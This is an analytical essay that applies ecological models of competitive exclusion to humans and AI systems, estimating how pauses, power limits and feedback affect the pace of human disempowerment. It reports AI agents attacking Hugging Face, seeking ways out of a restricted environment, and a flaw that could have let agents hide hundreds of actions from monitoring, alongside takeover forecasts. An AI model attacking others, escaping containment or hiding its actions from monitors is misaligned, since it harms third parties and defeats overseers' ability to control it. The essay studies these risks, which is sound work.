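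The disturbances changed what people at OpenAI did. Researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, and grew faster after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the pauses had little visible effect on the agents' abilities. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, a period that includes both pauses, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. GPT-6.2 was on sale by late November. Nobody knows how high these success rates would have been without the pauses.

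The effect is small because, if the time horizon doubles every four months, eleven days without progress leave it only about 6 per cent shorter than it would otherwise have been. A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. The more basic problem is that a pause stops the gap from widening for a while but does not narrow it, and a species can gain ground only when its competitor loses some.

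To see the difference, suppose AI systems use 1 per cent of some contested resource and people use 99 per cent, and AI's use grows 30 per cent a year faster than people's. The table shows how long it takes until AI systems use 99 per cent and people use 1 per cent. A halt means both uses grow equally fast, and a reversal means people gain at the rate they had been losing.

| What happens each year | Years until AI has 99 per cent |
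|---|---|
| No interruption | 35 |
| A halt of 11 days | 36 |
| A halt of two months | 42 |
| A reversal of two months | 53 |
| A reversal of six months | Never, on average |

Halting the trend for two months every year would delay the outcome by only seven years. To stop it, people would need to gain ground half the time, and they did not gain ground in any month of 2026.

Limits on power supply work like a halt. A company that can't get a grid connection can't open its next data centre, but its existing ones keep running. AI can also do more with the same power supply over time, because newer models need less computing for the same result. On most of OpenAI's published benchmark graphs, GPT-6.2 reached any given score at a far lower price than its rivals. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would stop progress within twelve months,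 although it said it had little confidence in this conclusion. A reversal would require data centres to shut down and stay shut while people took over their work. A long war or power crisis might do that, but either would also harm people.

### How long exclusion would take

Hutchinson expected change to protect a weaker competitor only if exclusion takes about as long as the environment takes to change. The leading AI model, its price and its abilities all change every few months. If excluding people from a resource takes 35 years, as in the example, it takes about a hundred times as long as those changes. That is Hutchinson's third case, that of birds and mammals, in which the best competitor over the whole pattern of change wins. Faster change moves the case further in that direction, so the speed of AI development, which made the argument seem promising, counts against it.

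The next table varies the speed at which AI gains on people, from the same starting shares. It compares the exclusion time with two environmental times: four months, about how often new models come out, and twenty years, roughly how long political and economic systems might take to change course.

| AI's yearly gain on people | Exclusion time | If conditions change every four months | If conditions change every twenty years |
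|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 years | Exclusion much slower than change | Exclusion much slower than change |
| 30% | 35 years | Exclusion much slower than change | Roughly equal |
| Doubling | 13 years | Exclusion much slower than change | Roughly equal |
| Tenfold | 4 years | Exclusion much slower than change | Exclusion much faster than change |

The middle case needs slow reversals. If AI gained on people by 30 per cent a year, people would still hold about a third of the resource after twenty years, and they could win back their losses if the advantage then reversed for another twenty. If the gain were a doubling each year, people would hold less than 1 per cent before the advantage reversed. Nothing guarantees that it would reverse at all, and the later models' conditions for coexistence are almost as strict as Hutchinson's. In Klausmeier's model, a rare species does recover, but each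 species still needs the advantage for at least a third of the time.

Some forecasts instead imply rapid exclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return in 2027. On a timescale like Christiano's, people would be excluded from control before most legislatures had passed a law, as in Hutchinson's first case.

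### What could carry people through bad periods

Under the storage effect, seeds and long-lived adults help species survive bad periods. Property, savings, law and skills might do the same for people, but each depends on something that a long decline would erode.

Savings differ from seeds because their owners have to live on them. At a return of 5 per cent a year, a household needs savings worth twenty years of spending to live on the returns indefinitely. With five years' worth, it would run out of money in about six years. People who own land or shares in AI companies would do better, because they would gain from AI's growth even if nobody wanted their labour. They would be better off than almost anyone in history, but ownership is very unequal. According to the *Scientific American* piece, the early danger is likely to come from hybrids, such as companies owned by humans and run by machines.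 The gains would go to the owners, a minority of people, while people without control of AI would lose their work and income.

Property also depends on law, since a title to land protects its owner only as far as courts and police enforce it. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small steps without any takeover, see this as the weak point. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, custom and consent. As AI replaces each of these, they need people less and are under less pressure to keep old promises. *Scientific American* describes two states run by AI in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One spends its resources on its citizens' comfort, while the other spends less on them and more on technology. The second state grows stronger and may eventually take over the first. A right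 that continually uses up its guarantor's resources is a poor store, because competition favours guarantors who drop it.

Skills fade without practice, and new people can learn them only while somebody still has them. People can therefore build up a store of skills only while they still have some advantage over AI. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, people keep their ability to manage without AI only if AI systems fail often enough.

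AI systems have an effective equivalent of a resting stage. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can be stored on a disk for years at almost no cost, and a company that lifts a pause can start again where it stopped. Methods discovered before the pause also remain available. The formula for the storage effect applies in the same way to humans and AI systems, and in this case the side that is already gaining also loses less in its bad periods.

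Whether people can regain control after losing it depends on how they lost it. OpenAI regained control of its agents in September. It contained the incident, set other agents to look for ways out of the restricted environment, repaired the flaws they found and restarted training. It could do this because people could still switch the systems off and read records of their actions. But those records were incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

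Losing control gradually would be harder to undo. Groups that regained lost power often had something the powerful needed, as strikers did when factories could not run without them. People whom the economy no longer needs would lack that bargaining power, and their position would weaken further as fewer others needed them. In ecological terms, being rare would be a disadvantage. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, sees strong forces pushing towards handing the future over to AI, and adds that once somebody has built a superintelligence, all the known alternatives to a handover look worse in one way or another. Not everyone is as pessimistic. But the argument from change requires people to recover repeatedly and reliably, and so far they have recovered control only from systems that they still owned and could turn off.

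### Survival is a low standard

Ecologists count a species as persisting if it still exists, however rare it is. Hutchinson considered an alga too rare for most microscopists to notice to be in no danger of extinction. By the same standard, humanity would have survived if ten thousand people remained, although more than 99.999 per cent of the present population would be gone.

Even a proof of stable coexistence would not solve this problem. A positive invasion growth rate protects a species only after most of the loss has happened, and it does not determine the level where the species settles. In the example of the algae and the vitamin, one species was safe from exclusion though it made up only 1 per cent of the total.

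People could avoid extinction and still lose control over their lives. Some writers who expect AI systems to spare humanity suggest that people might live much like domesticated cats, fed and protected. Cats are in no danger of extinction and are a great success by ecologists' standards, but they do not decide where they live or whether they may breed. An argument about persistence applies equally to that future and to one in which people still run their own affairs.

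### Change that AI systems cause themselves

In Hutchinson's explanation, the weather changes independently of the algae, whereas AI systems may cause much of the change that is supposed to hold them back. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. If the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, AI would account for roughly 40 per cent of its present progress.

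That estimate is very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

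What matters for coexistence is whether AI's success makes its next success easier or harder. Let L be the natural log of the ratio of AI's share of the resource to people's, and let L₀ be its starting value. In the earlier example L rises by 0.26 a year, which is growth of 30 per cent. Now let the rate depend on how far AI has already come:

dL/dt = 0.26 + b (L − L₀)

If b is 0.1, each gain speeds up the next one, and AI goes from 1 to 99 per cent of the resource in about 15 years instead of 35. If b is −0.1, each gain slows the next one, and AI's share settles at about 12 per cent, so people keep most of the resource permanently. After a disturbance in either direction, the share returns to that level. Huisman and Weissing's cycling algae have this second kind of feedback.

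AI research that speeds up AI research is feedback of the first kind. The best evidence for the second kind is the two pauses of 2026. Both followed incidents that AI systems caused, and the first pause brought more people into safety work. AI's advance therefore did produce some resistance, but it has been weak compared with the trend. The resistance also depends on people noticing what the systems do, so an AI system that hid its actions, as the flaw reported by METR and Redwood would have allowed, would not provoke a pause.
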